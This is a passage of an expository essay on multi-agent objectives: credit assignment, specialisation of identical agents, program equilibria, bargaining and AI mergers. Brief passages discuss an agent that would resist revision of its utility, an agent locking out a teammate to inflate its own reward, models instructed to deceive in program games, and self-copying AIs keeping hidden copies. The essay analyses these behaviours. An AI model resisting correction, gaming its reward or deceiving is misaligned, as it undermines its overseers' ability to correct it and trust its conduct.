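In *Using Collective Intelligence to Route Internet Traffic*, Wolpert, Tumer and Frank tested Wonderful Life utilities on two small simulated networks. Conventional routers send each packet of data along its own quickest path, much as the drivers in Braess's paradox do. The world utility was the total delay, which the researchers wanted to keep low. Traffic bound for the same destination shared one private utility, based on how much delay that traffic added at each router. Packets carried a running total of this added delay, and the destination sent the total back to the routers that had handled them.

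Shortest-path routers that knew the recent load on every other router produced delays about 12.5% above the optimum. Routers with the same knowledge and Wonderful Life utilities reached the optimum. A third system, which learned from local observations, came 36% closer to the optimum than the shortest-path routers did. Under the heaviest traffic on the larger network, average delays were 6.94 for the shortest-path routers, 6.35 for the Wonderful Life routers with full knowledge and 6.82 for the third system. The third system didn't rely on local information alone, because its routers chose at random between the path they had learned to prefer and the path picked by the shortest-path system with full knowledge. In Wolpert and Tumer's experiments on Braess's paradox, shortest-path routing performed up to 32% worse per packet than the COIN system.

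The El Farol bar problem gives a cleaner comparison of private utilities. In the economist Brian Arthur's original puzzle, people decide whether to visit a bar that is enjoyable only when it isn't too crowded. In Wolpert and Tumer's version, 168 agents each choose one of seven nights every week. A night with *x* visitors is worth *x*·e<sup>−*x*/6</sup>, which is highest when six agents come. Only 42 agents are needed to give every night six visitors, so the best arrangement sends six agents to each of six nights and the other 132 to the seventh.

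All the agents used the same simple learning method, which kept a running estimate of the reward for each night. The researchers averaged 50 runs for each private utility. When agents received an equal share of their night's value, the group did badly and got worse as the agents learned. Groups that received *G* and groups that received the Wonderful Life utility both reached the best arrangement, but those with *G* took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as the others. In a version where only one night counted, groups with *G* took 1,250 weeks, five times as long as those with the Wonderful Life utility. An agent with the Wonderful Life utility needed to know the attendance only on its own night, while calculating *G* required the attendance on all seven.

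The choice of *F* mattered more in larger groups. In *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, Tumer and Wolpert assigned one agent to each of many faulty measuring devices, and the agents chose which devices to combine so that their errors cancelled out. With 1,000 devices, agents using the Aristocrat utility did about 20 times better than a simple search that kept the best combination found so far. With the Wonderful Life utility, which takes less computation, results improved only about as fast as with random choice as the number of devices grew.

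The choice of null move also affects how well the group does. In the study with Bandari, agents chose music formats, and the group did much better when the null move was to choose every format than when it was to choose none, although both versions are factored. On another task, packing 20 items into as few bins as possible, searches with the Wonderful Life utility used an average of 3.3 bins after 200 steps, compared with 7.8 for searches with *G*.

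These are strong results for a method that assumes so little about how agents learn. But they come from one group of researchers, who knew the exact formula for *G* in their simulations. A company that wants satisfied customers doesn't have an exact formula for customer satisfaction.

### Credit assignment in teams of language models

Researchers who train teams of language models face the same problem, called *credit assignment*. A team might exchange twenty messages and then give one answer, which earns a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) notes that sharing this reward hides individual contributions and can encourage free-riding. Its main method scores each agent by comparing the team's result with its result without that agent, which is a Wonderful Life utility with removal as the null move.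 In tests on mathematics, one agent thought about a problem and the other solved it. Individual credit often helped, but the gains varied across models and sets of problems. The older theory would also predict the smallest benefit for a pair, because each agent has only one teammate adding noise to its reward.

How much individual credit helps also depends on how the team's reward combines its members' answers. *COSAC* (2026) reports an experiment in which several agents answer multiple-choice questions. One team reward is the fraction of agents that are right. Another is zero unless the most common answer is right, in which case it rises with the number of agents that agree on it. If one agent in four is right and the other three agree on a wrong answer, the reward is 0.25 under the first rule and zero under the second. COSAC, a method of counterfactual credit, did best under both rules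 and under a mixture of the two. Its lead was largest under the second rule, plausibly because the value of an agent's answer then depends more on the others' answers. The test used only ten questions, so it is weak evidence about how well the method works elsewhere.

A null move is harder to evaluate in a conversation. In the bar problem, the designer can subtract one visitor from a formula, but deleting a message may change everything that teammates write afterwards. Text-based teams can return to any decision whose inputs are on record, and *The Trace Is the State* (2026) uses this in a method called C3. The method substitutes a different action at that point, lets the rest of the team continue to the end and observes the reward. A robot team would have to reset the physical world to do this, so robotics researchers usually estimate the alternative outcome instead.

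Replaying conversations takes a lot of computing. Trying three alternatives to each of twenty messages means running 60 partial conversations for a single problem. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, lists the growing amount of computing as C3's main limitation. It also identifies C3 as the only method in its selection that estimates counterfactual credit for individual messages. The survey also covers Agent Lightning, a framework that Microsoft Research released in 2025. Agent Lightning can pass separate rewards to agents and to their tool calls, but developers must decide how to divide the credit.

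Some teams still train on one shared reward. *s³* (2026) gives a successful team between 0.75 and 1, depending on how much of its text allowance it used (0.875 for half), and gives a failing team 0. A team succeeds if at least one agent reaches the right answer. The designers rejected an average over the agents because it would reward each agent for being right itself, and so encourage agents to solve the problem separately and then argue their way to a consensus. This choice concerns *G*, but it also matters for private utilities, because a factored private utility reproduces any mistake in *G*.

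### Rewards that differ from the team's objective

Factored utilities aren't always best for agents that learn or plan imperfectly. Wolpert and Lawson simulated groups of 50 agents whose opening moves set off a chain of later changes. Some non-factored utilities with much less noise consistently outperformed their factored counterparts. An agent that usually picks the right move using a slightly wrong measure can serve the group better than one that can't learn the right measure.

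Liu, Singh, Lewis and colleagues reached the related conclusion that teams of bounded agents, which have limited ability to compute or plan, can do better with individual rewards that differ from the team's objective. Suppose an agent in the valley can plan only one day ahead, and the best place for a new well is two days' walk away. If the agent receives a reward only when people have clean water, setting out and staying at home look equally good. A reward for getting closer to the site would make setting out the better choice.

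The extra reward makes up for the agent's short planning horizon, so it is less useful to an agent that can plan the whole trip. It can even do harm, because an agent rewarded for approaching the site may still walk there after another agent has dug the well. The best private utility therefore depends on the agent's abilities as well as on *G*, and a designer may need to revise it as the agent improves.

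### Whether revising a private utility changes an agent's preferences

Wolpert and Tumer tested such revisions in a version of the bar problem with leaders and followers. Each leader had two followers, who always went on the night the leader chose. A leader's Wonderful Life utility is correct only if the null move includes the followers, because the leader's choice determines theirs. Some leaders' utilities left out their own followers.

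Suppose *G* is 1 if a leader and its followers all go on the good night and 0 if they all go on the bad one. It would be 1.5 if the leader went on the bad night and its followers on the good one, but that can't happen. If the null move shifts only the leader to the bad night, the leader gets 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 for choosing the good night and 0 for choosing the bad one, so it learns to choose the bad night. After 500 weeks, a separate program identified which agents tended to go out on the same nights and rewrote each agent's private utility to include the two agents it matched most closely. The group's performance quickly rose to the best possible level, although *G* stayed the same throughout. Wolpert and Tumer call this outside revision *macrolearning*.

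If a leader wanted a high private utility for its own sake, the program changed the leader's terminal goal, which is a preference change. This is true even if *G* stayed fixed, because *G* is the designer's measure of the group and may not be what any member wants. A leader that could foresee the change would have had reason to resist it.

But suppose the leader wanted *G* itself and used the private utility only to judge its own moves. Then the program corrected a mistaken belief about who follows whom, which the leader would have corrected itself if it had seen the attendance records. The correction improved the private utility and left the leader's terminal goal unchanged. Similarly, the agent that walks to the well can treat its daily progress as an instrumental goal and drop it once the well is finished.

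Wolpert and Tumer say that one can treat the stored numbers that define a private utility as inputs to a fixed function, or say that the utility itself changes over time. The mathematics fits both descriptions, and their simple learners couldn't object to a revision or ask for one, so the experiment isn't evidence for either. It does show that a group can benefit greatly from revised objectives while *G* stays the same, and the result doesn't require the members' terminal goals to change.

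More capable agents would act differently depending on whether they wanted *G* or their private utility for its own sake. Suppose A and B are both at the site worth 10, while C covers the site worth 3. A's Wonderful Life utility is 0, because B would cover the first site without it. If A can lock B out, its utility rises to 10 while *G* stays at 13. An agent that wants *G* has no reason to do this, but an agent that wants its private utility does. The designer can remove this incentive by including B in A's null move. *G* without both agents is 3, so A then gets 10 whether or not it locks B out. But the designer has to know in advance that A can lock B out.

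## How identical agents come to specialise

Agents with well-designed objectives can still interfere with each other by all making the same choice at once. Suppose A and B, the exact copies in the valley, each spend the day repairing pumps at one of two sites. The group scores 10 if they cover both sites and 4 if they go to the same one. Both copies aim for the highest score, and neither prefers one site to the other.

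If the copies are deterministic and have identical inputs, they go to the same site and score 4. Greater intelligence wouldn't help, because any reasoning that sends A north sends B north too.

### Breaking the symmetry

Chance can separate the copies. If each tosses its own fair coin, they go to different sites half the time and average 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. Fair coins work best because, if each copy goes north with probability *p*, they separate with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is highest, at one half, when *p* = 0.5. Random choice is wasteful in larger groups too, since ten agents choosing at random among ten sites leave about 3.5 sites empty on average.

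If the job comes up every day and each copy can see where the other went, they can keep tossing coins until they separate and then stay where they are. On average, they have one bad day before they separate, and then they score 10 every day. Each copy may then specialise by learning the quirks of its own pumps, even though only a coin toss originally set them apart. Swapping the two would then make the group perform worse until each had learned its new job.

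If the agents have identity numbers, with A as number 1 and B as number 2, both can follow the rule "number 1 goes north, number 2 goes south" and score 10 from the first day. Being identical helps, because copies that reason alike are likely to choose the same rule.

Both copies have the same rule and the same goal. B now believes that it is number 2, but its goal still doesn't refer to B. The copies therefore need different information to take different roles, but they don't need different goals. Instead of using a number, a copy could go to the nearest site, or to whichever one its partner isn't heading for.

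In *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025) trained pairs of simulated agents to reach two goals. Both agents received the same reward, based on whichever goal they had covered less well. In some pairs each agent had its own neural network, and in others the two agents shared one. When the agents couldn't sense each other, those with a shared network both headed for the midpoint between the goals, while those with separate networks took one goal each. The researchers then added a proximity sensor. As its range increased, the advantage of separate networks shrank, because agents with a shared network could detect each other and pursue different goals. This shows that agents with the same network and reward can take different roles, although this part of the study used only four training runs.

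### When specialisation pays

Agents that can take different roles don't always benefit from doing so. Suppose A and B each have an hour to divide between drilling a well and laying its pipe. Their outputs on each task add up, and the group's score is the lower of the two totals, because a well is useless without its pipe. The table shows how the score depends on what an agent produces in *x* hours.

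| Output from *x* hours | Both split their time evenly | Each does one task |
|---|---|---|
| *x*² | 0.5 | 1 |
| *x* | 1 | 1 |
| √*x* | 1.41 | 1 |

In the first row, half an hour yields only 0.25, so two agents who split their time produce 0.5 of each task. These are increasing returns, where doubling the time more than doubles the output. They can occur when a job takes time to set up or when workers improve with practice. In the last row, half an hour yields about 0.71, so two agents who split their time produce 1.41 of each task. These are diminishing returns, which are common when an agent does the easiest or most valuable part of a job first.

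Amir and colleagues prove a more general result. In their model, one function turns the agents' efforts on a task into a score for that task, and another function, *U*, combines the task scores into the team's reward:

*R* = *U*(*T*<sub>1</sub>, *T*<sub>2</sub>, …, *T*<sub>M</sub>)

They define the *heterogeneity gain* as the best reward available when agents can divide their effort differently, minus the best available when they must all divide it in the same way. In many cases, each task score is the sum of the agents' outputs, and the gain depends on the shape of the curve relating an agent's output to its effort, *x*. If the curve bends downwards, like √*x*, the gain is zero as long as a higher task score never lowers the reward. If it bends upwards, like *x*², and the reward rises whenever any task score does, the gain is positive unless the best identical plan puts everyone on a single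 task.

The drilling example shows why. Start with both agents splitting their hour. Then let A take over B's half-hour of drilling, and B take over A's half-hour of pipe-laying. Each task still gets one hour in total, but now from one agent instead of two. With increasing returns, one full hour produces more than two half-hours, so both outputs rise. With diminishing returns, both fall. (The lower-of-two rule doesn't quite meet the theorem's condition for a positive gain, because raising the higher output leaves the score unchanged, but the table shows a gain anyway.)

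Increasing returns favour concentrated effort, but agents need to concentrate on different tasks only if the group needs more than one task done. If the score were the sum of the drilling and pipe-laying outputs, with each output still *x*², the two agents would score 2 whether they both spent the whole hour drilling or each did a different task.

These results assume that agents can divide their effort. If each agent can be in only one place, identical agents crowd together, and differences become useful in more cases. Amir and colleagues give the example of a foraging game with four items, each of which one agent can collect alone. Five identical agents would all go to the same item and collect one per step, but if they could spread out, they could collect all four.

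When the researchers trained groups of four agents on four tasks, the results were close to the theory. Agents that each had to choose a single task showed exactly the predicted gains. For agents that could divide their effort, the theory predicted a gain of 0.75, and the measured gains were 0.69 and 0.72 under two different rewards. The test also correctly predicted which rewards would favour different roles in a simulated football drill, although the theory covered only part of the drill's reward.

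Agents with separate networks each have to learn for themselves, which slows learning. On a task where eight agents all had to make the same choice, teams with separate networks scored 0.75 lower on average than teams that shared one, although results varied widely between runs. Both kinds of team could in theory have done equally well, so the deficit came from slower learning. Amir and colleagues also leave open how an environment's response to the agents' actions affects the benefits of having different roles.

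### Simulated specialists and generalists

An agent with a narrow job also has less to keep track of, which may help it even without increasing returns. Meluso, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks*, examined this in about 1.7 million simulated trials. Each agent was a standard optimisation routine, which adjusts numbers to raise a score, rather than a language model. Every group had 32 numbers to set, divided equally among 2, 4, 8 or 16 agents.

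In this study, a specialist was an agent with few links to other agents, and a generalist was one with many. The researchers linked the agents in 18 kinds of network, and each agent could read only its own numbers and those controlled by the agents it was linked to. It tried to maximise the group's objective as calculated from those numbers. If the objective was the average of all 32 numbers, an agent with one link in a group of eight would maximise the average of the eight numbers it could see. The agents all had the same search ability, so specialists differed from generalists only in how much they could see of what others were doing.

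The groups worked on 30 mathematical tasks, from simple averages to rugged landscapes with many false peaks. Scores ran from 0 to 1. The researchers also varied how far an agent could move each number in one step, from 0.1% of its range to the whole range. All the agents moved at the same time, and a trial ended when the group's score settled or after 100 steps. The table gives average results for groups of eight at the three smaller step sizes.

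| Largest move per step | No links | Everyone linked |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of range | 0.956 in 11 steps | 0.896 in 14 steps |
| 1% of range | 0.937 in 76 steps | 0.873 in 59 steps |
| 0.1% of range | 0.628 in 97 steps | 0.674 in 91 steps |

Meluso and colleagues explain the reversal by how hard each agent's search is. If an agent can make only tiny moves, the landscape around it looks smooth, and seeing the others' numbers helps it tell which way is uphill. With larger moves, it has to search an area with many false peaks. An agent linked to all seven others then has to deal with 32 numbers instead of four, and it can't search such a large space well with the same amount of computing. At the smallest step size, many groups ran out of time before they had finished improving. Networks with half of the possible links still scored 99.7% as much as fully linked ones at that step size, although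 they took longer.

At the two larger step sizes in the table, the best groups had no links. The designer had divided the numbers among the members, who worked without reading anything from each other. These groups benefited from the division of labour, but interaction made them worse, which is evidence against the kind of synergy that would make a group more than its separate members. Groups restricted to the smallest moves did benefit from interaction.

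The effect of network structure also depended on the type of task. Meluso and colleagues rated how far each task involved generating new solutions, choosing between options, coordinating decisions or negotiating between competing objectives. Averaged over all tasks, network properties had small effects of about 0.07 standard deviations. Dense links were associated with scores 1.60 standard deviations above average on coordination tasks, 0.97 above on choosing tasks and 0.87 above on generating tasks. On negotiation tasks, dense links were associated with scores 0.55 standard deviations below average, and sparser networks with a few generalists connecting the specialists did better. The researchers suggest that densely linked groups may settle on a poor compromise before looking for one that suits everyone.

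These figures combine the effects of the network and the task type, so a designer couldn't expect to gain 1.60 standard deviations just by adding links. The fully linked network did worse on coordination tasks and better on negotiation tasks than its density would suggest. This part of the analysis also left out networks with disconnected members, including the unlinked groups that did so well in the table.

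The step-size results held up with two other optimisation methods. Agents that tried random changes showed a weaker effect at the smallest step size and the opposite effect at 10%, so the pattern may depend on agents searching deliberately. The links stayed fixed, and the agents didn't build up skills from one trial to the next. The experiments therefore address how much agents should know about each other's work, but can't show whether identical agents would develop lasting expertise.

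### Specialisation among copies of one model

Developers often create specialists by giving copies of one language model different instructions, such as telling one to write a program and another to review it. Genewein and colleagues call specialisation in today's AI collectives "often superficial", because it usually comes from prompts or from the way general-purpose agents organise themselves. They conclude that the gains often come from working in parallel. Human organisations gain from this too, but they also benefit from combining specialists who know different things. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open research question whether a group of copies can get this second benefit, perhaps by starting from different prompts. There is little evidence either way from frontier models, since developers train them to be as general as possible.

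The difference between two copies of an agent can be superficial. If one has just been told to program and the other to review, they could swap instructions and the group would lose almost nothing. It would lose more if the programmer had spent a week working through one part of a large codebase and couldn't easily hand over what it had learned.

Genewein and colleagues describe a cycle in which specialists use fewer resources, the resources saved support more members, and the larger group can specialise further. They think this cycle greatly increased what human societies could do, and remark that Einstein couldn't have derived general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt to survive. But they are unsure that the cycle will matter as much for AI, because people need years to learn a profession, whereas a model can become a specialist quickly through a prompt or some extra training.

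Suppose ten trades each take 1,000 hours to learn. Ten people would need 100,000 hours in total to all learn every trade, but only 10,000 hours to learn one each. If ten copies of an AI agent could pass on everything they learned, they would need just 10,000 hours in total for every copy to know every trade. Easy sharing would remove one of the main sources of increasing returns, the time that people save by not learning each other's jobs. Specialising could still save setup time and let each copy keep fewer things in mind.

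Copies can also specialise for a single job. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) describes agents that *fork*, or create running copies of themselves. An agent with a complex task gives each copy a different subtask and then combines their results. A copy that gets stuck can fork in turn, so the group grows when a problem is hard and shrinks once it is solved. If each agent made three copies, there would be 81 copies four levels below the first agent, but no agent would have more than three reports to read.

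Forking an agent creates the symmetry problem again, because the two versions start with the same memories and each needs to find out which one it is. Unix-like operating systems already have a way to do this for ordinary programs. The instruction that forks a program returns 0 to the new copy and a different number to the original, so the two can follow the same code and do different things.

Evans and colleagues compare such roles to those in a courtroom, where "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well defined no matter who fills them. An agent with a fixed utility function could take up such a role and leave it without changing its goals. However, their paper is a short perspective piece, and they don't measure how well groups that fork and recombine perform. The closest evidence they cite is their own study of individual reasoning models, in which the models appeared to simulate debates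 between different points of view. They report that these debates explain the models' greater accuracy on hard problems, but a debate inside one model may not work like one between separate agents.

Combining reports is also much easier than combining what the copies have learned. A forum essay, *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right*, questions whether advanced AIs would stay separate. People specialise and trade partly because they can't copy knowledge directly from one brain to another. But the essay argues that an AI that had mastered contract law could send another AI the relevant *weights*, the numbers that store what a neural network has learned. As evidence that intelligence tends towards a single general system, the essay points out that the same few frontier models lead at virtually every task AI can do well, and that specialised rivals are soon overtaken.

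Several commenters objected that a model can be the best at nearly everything without doing it all at once. Each job needs its own context, such as a company's internal documents, and a model's context window eventually fills up. Sharing weights could also become harder if copies keep learning on the job, because their weights might drift apart until one copy could no longer use what another had learned, though the better copy could still be cloned whole.

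The essay's author replied that the context for most jobs is probably small, since people become competent at the vast majority of jobs within six months to three years, and spend part of that time learning general skills that the AI would already have. A single system could hold the context for many jobs and switch between them. The disagreement was about whether important new contexts will grow as fast as a model's capacity to absorb them. One commenter guessed that they always would.

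The success of general models shows that developers may need only one design, but not that they need only one running copy. Two copies that spend a month on different jobs will end up knowing different things. How long they stay specialised depends on how easily they can share that knowledge.

### Cheaper communication and larger minds

Easier communication can encourage agents to specialise or make it easier for them to merge. Coase's reasoning about firms helps explain why. Suppose a job costs a firm 10 to do internally and 12 to buy from outside, including the cost of finding a supplier and checking the work. The firm does the job itself. If better communication reduces the internal cost to 6 and the outside cost to 5, the firm will hire a specialist. If it reduces the internal cost to 4 and the outside cost to 5, the firm will keep the job and may take on more.

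The same applies to minds whose parts can work together or separately. Fast, accurate communication lets an agent rely on others for skills it used to need, so it can concentrate on a narrower job. But it also makes a mind with many parts easier to coordinate, so the mind can grow. As communication among people has improved, firms and states have grown much larger, and networks of tiny contractors haven't replaced large firms. Open-ended work such as research is especially hard to buy from outside, because the buyer often can't say in advance what a good result would be.

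Specialisation and merger can also happen together, as when single-celled organisms evolved into animals. A liver cell depends on other cells for almost everything its single-celled ancestors did for themselves, but the body can find food and defend itself. Nearly all of the body's cells carry the same genes, and chemical signals help determine which kind of cell each becomes, much as the identity numbers determined where A and B went. If AI agents could exchange information fast enough, they might form a similar whole, which an observer could describe equally well as a crowd of specialists or one large mind.

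This is speculation about systems that could share memories and skills directly, which people can't do and current models do only in limited ways. Even such systems couldn't merge completely across great distances, because signals can't travel faster than light. Variety might also survive because similar minds would share weaknesses that a different kind of mind could exploit. Some agents might also refuse to merge. Copies with one impersonal goal would have no reason to value their independence for its own sake, but agents with different goals would first have to agree on the merged mind's goals.

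## Groups whose members have different fixed goals

Agents can work together for a long time without agreeing on goals. Suppose from here on that A looks after the valley's people and B looks after its forest, and that neither will ever care about what the other wants. They can still trade, bargain over joint projects and make commitments that are conditional on each other's. They can also hand everything they own to a new agent that serves them both.

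### Trade and bargaining

A owns ten fields on the hillside and B owns ten by the river. Each hillside field is worth 1 to A, because little food grows there, and 4 to B, which can plant oaks. Each riverside field is worth 4 to A and 1 to B. Because their goals differ, swapping all their fields raises each agent's total from 10 to 40.

Agents who make a deal usually still have to decide how to divide the gain. Suppose agents A and B can produce 12 truckloads of building material together, but none alone. Any split that uses all 12 loads is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that neither agent can get more without the other getting less, and this includes giving all 12 to A. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the split that maximises the product of the two gains, measured from what each side would have with no deal. If each agent values every load equally, each gets 6, because 6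 × 6 = 36 is more than 7 × 5 = 35. The scale used to measure each agent's gains doesn't matter, because doubling all of B's numbers doubles every product, so the same split still has the largest one.

The split does depend on what each agent could get alone. If A could find 4 loads without B's help, the product would be (*x* − 4)(12 − *x*), which is highest when A gets 8. A can therefore gain by falsely claiming that it could find 4 loads alone. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) lists such exaggeration among the open problems for parties who want to share control of an AI system.

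A deal also has to hold when one side regrets it. Suppose A would win a fight over the river nine times in ten, but the fight would ruin much of the land. Both would do better to draw lots with the same odds. But if nothing binds A to the result, it can fight anyway after losing the draw, which would give it the river 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 99% of the time. So B has no reason to accept the draw unless it can be sure A will abide by the result.

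People often rely on courts for this. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes a legal contract as a conditional commitment, because each side binds itself on condition that the other does too. In its other example, sellers promise to match their competitors' prices, which can make the monopoly price the best choice for all of them. The commitment then helps the sellers cooperate at their customers' expense.

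### Programs that read each other

Software agents may be able to make binding commitments without a court to enforce them. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) considers players who each submit a computer program to act for them. The programs can read one another before they choose. In a *program equilibrium*, no player can do better by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs.

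In the battery game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. But suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. The two programs match, so they cooperate and each player gets 3 batteries. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even if they play only once. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), McAfee (1984) and Howard (1988) had already found this solution.

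The players can have different goals even though their programs must match letter for letter. The programs only act on the players' behalf, and their text doesn't need to mention what the players care about, such as people or forests.

Tennenholtz also proves a more general result about which payoffs such programs can secure. A player's *threat point* is the lowest payoff that the others can force on it when it responds as well as it can. A program equilibrium can achieve any combination of average payoffs that the players could produce by each choosing an action, perhaps at random, as long as every player gets at least their threat point. In this equilibrium, all players submit the same program, which specifies what each player does and how the rest punish anyone who submits a different program.

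In the battery game, both threat points are 1, so the players can each get 3 batteries in equilibrium. In another equilibrium, B always cooperates and A cooperates only half the time, so A gets 4 batteries on average and B gets 1.5. B accepts this because it would get at most 1 by submitting a different program. Players can therefore use programs to enforce a bargain, but they still have to choose which one.

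Tennenholtz's players need a common programming language, and every program has to reach a decision instead of running forever. Each player also needs to know that the program it reads is the one the other player will run. If A could show B one program and run another, B would have no reason to cooperate.

Comparing the programs' texts is a fragile test. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), an earlier paper by Critch, points out that a trivial change to one program, such as an added comment, makes the other program defect. Two agents that wrote their programs separately would almost never produce the same text.

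*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) uses a proof instead of the comparison. A program called FairBot looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each must first find a proof about the other. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains this with Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic which says that if a formal system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" for some statement S, then it can prove S.

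If there were a proof that both FairBots cooperate, both would find it and cooperate. The formal system can prove this from the two programs' code. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove that both cooperate, so each FairBot finds the proof it was looking for and cooperates. If the opponent is going to defect, a sound system can't prove that it will cooperate, so FairBot defects too. The 2022 note reports that proof-based programs generally cooperate with one another even when they differ.

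Programs can also run each other instead of reasoning about each other. If each always simulated the other, they would never finish. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that cooperates without simulating with a small probability, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what it does. If that probability is 0.1, two such programs go about ten levels deep on average before one cooperates without simulating, and every level above then copies it. In the battery game, a program that always defects against this one gets 5 batteries a tenth of the time and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.4. It would get 3 by cooperating.

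With a third player, the programs may never stop running, because each has two others to simulate. Each simulation starts an average of 1.8 more, so the tenth generation would contain about 357 simulations. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* shows how to make programs stop with more than two players. It also extends the theory to players with private information, whose programs can commit to revealing it under agreed conditions.

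Language models can already read and write simple programs of this sort. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed models 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% of the time after the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings.

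They then had another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Some copies had instructions to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. In a simulation of long-run competition on the repeated dilemma, all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable. In a harder game of collecting coins on a grid, the plain payoff maximisers took over. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first round and relied more on the history of play after that.

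Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave each side perfect access to the other's program, which may be unrealistic outside an experiment. A short program is also much easier to check than a neural network. The forum post *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* compares AIs reading each other's source code to people looking at each other's MRI scans. An AI could avoid this problem by sending a short, readable program to act for it, as Kimi K2 did, but only where a short program can do the task.

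### Merging into one agent

Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, argued that AIs might do better to merge into one than to trade with each other. Two companies that want to cooperate face a similar choice. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these difficulties but face a worse principal–agent problem among their staff.

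AIs could merge without that problem. A and B would build a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, then give it everything they own and know. They would need to check its goal only once, while building it. Dai thought this would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running, and suggested that a society of AIs might keep merging until only one was left.

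A's utility function doesn't change in such a merger. A accepts a successor that cares partly about the forest because it expects the valley's people to do better that way than with no deal. Dai also considered minds that can't merge but can rewrite themselves to share a combined utility function, with a trusted third party to check the result. Those minds would change their preferences (see "Whether changing preferences makes groups work better"). Dai noted that this process might stop with two groups left, because there would be no third party to check the result.

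Critics of this argument doubt that advanced AIs will have explicit utility functions to combine. If an AI's goals are spread through a neural network, merging two AIs may be no easier than merging two people. Dai answered that AIs might be able to isolate the parts of their networks that encode their goals. AIs with separable goals could merge, and might then outcompete those that couldn't. Another objection is that software that can copy itself anywhere is hard to punish for breaking a deal. Merging reduces the risk of a broken deal only if the original agents give up everything, including any hidden copies.

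The weighted average isn't an arbitrary choice. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that a group has to use one if it meets certain conditions. Each member maximises expected utility, and so does the group. They all assign the same probabilities to events. And whenever every member is indifferent between two options, the group is indifferent too. For A and B, the group's utility must then have this form, where *c* is a constant:

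*W*(*x*) = *w*<sub>A</sub>*u*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) + *w*<sub>B</sub>*u*<sub>B</sub>(*x*) + *c*

If the group also never goes against a unanimous preference, the weights don't need to be negative.

The indifference condition means that the group's utility can depend only on its members' utilities. Under expected utility, a fair coin toss between two options must give each member, and the group as a whole, the average of its utilities for those options. Only a weighted sum of the members' utilities plus a constant meets this requirement for every such coin toss.

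Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. A's and B's utilities also have no common scale, because doubling all of B's utilities and halving B's weight leaves every group decision the same. A and B still have to bargain, but now over the weights.

### Dividing a cake

Ngo thinks this kind of merged agent is too inflexible for its members to accept. In his example, A and B divide a cake, and each one's utility equals its share. The merged agent chooses A's share, *x*, to maximise *w*<sub>A</sub>*x* + *w*<sub>B</sub>(1 − *x*), so it gives the whole cake to whichever of them has the larger weight. If the weights are equal, it is indifferent between all possible divisions, and a tiny bribe could determine which one it chooses.

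A and B might both want the merged agent to value fairness, but no weighted sum of these two utilities favours an even split. They could toss a coin for the cake, but an expected-utility maximiser never strictly prefers a coin toss to both of its outcomes, and the loser would have good reason to back out.

Diminishing returns make the choice less extreme. If each agent's utility is the square root of its share, equal weights give each agent half the cake, and the total utility is about 1.41, compared with 1 if one agent gets it all. If A has twice B's weight, A gets four-fifths. The agents can now reach any division by adjusting the weights.

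They can still gain by lying. If B doubles all the utilities it reports, the merged agent treats it as though it had twice the weight and gives it four-fifths of the cake. A could insist on a common scale, with 0 for no cake and 1 for the whole cake, but B could then lie about the values in between. Suppose B falsely claims that its utility equals its share, so that it values each extra piece as much as the last, while A truthfully reports the square root of its share. The merged agent maximises √*x* + (1 − *x*), which is highest when A gets a quarter, so B gets three-quarters instead of half. Ngo concludes that an outsider who knew everyone's true utilities could build the weighted average, but that the members themselves usually can't.

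One commenter replied that Ngo had misjudged the linear case. An agent with linear utility cares only about how much cake it gets on average, so it should welcome a gamble that raises the average. Suppose two agents have 100 to spend. A cake will cost 10 for one of them and 12.5 for the other, but they don't yet know which will be which. If they split the money equally, one gets 5 cakes and the other gets 4, so each can expect 4.5. A merged agent with equal weights spends all the money on the agent whose cakes cost less. That agent gets 10 cakes and the other gets none, so each can expect 5.

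Another commenter argued that agents which are good at merging will want a Pareto optimal result and will get one by building an expected-utility maximiser. In some cases they would first have to toss a coin to decide which maximiser to build. With diminishing returns they usually wouldn't need the coin, because some set of weights on their goals would already give the division they wanted.

Ngo agreed with the first commenter's points, but thought the plan would fail if the bargaining was even slightly less than ideal. Each agent could gain by misstating what its cake costs. An agent that learned it would get no more cake would want to leave. A friend of A's could offer the merged agent cheap pies on condition that A eats them, which would divert some of B's money to feeding A.

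These problems are serious for agents that can't verify each other's goals or commit to a deal, but they matter much less if A and B can inspect each other fully and can't undo the merger. Ngo and his critics therefore disagree more about how closely real agents will meet Harsanyi's conditions than about his mathematics.

### When members disagree about the facts

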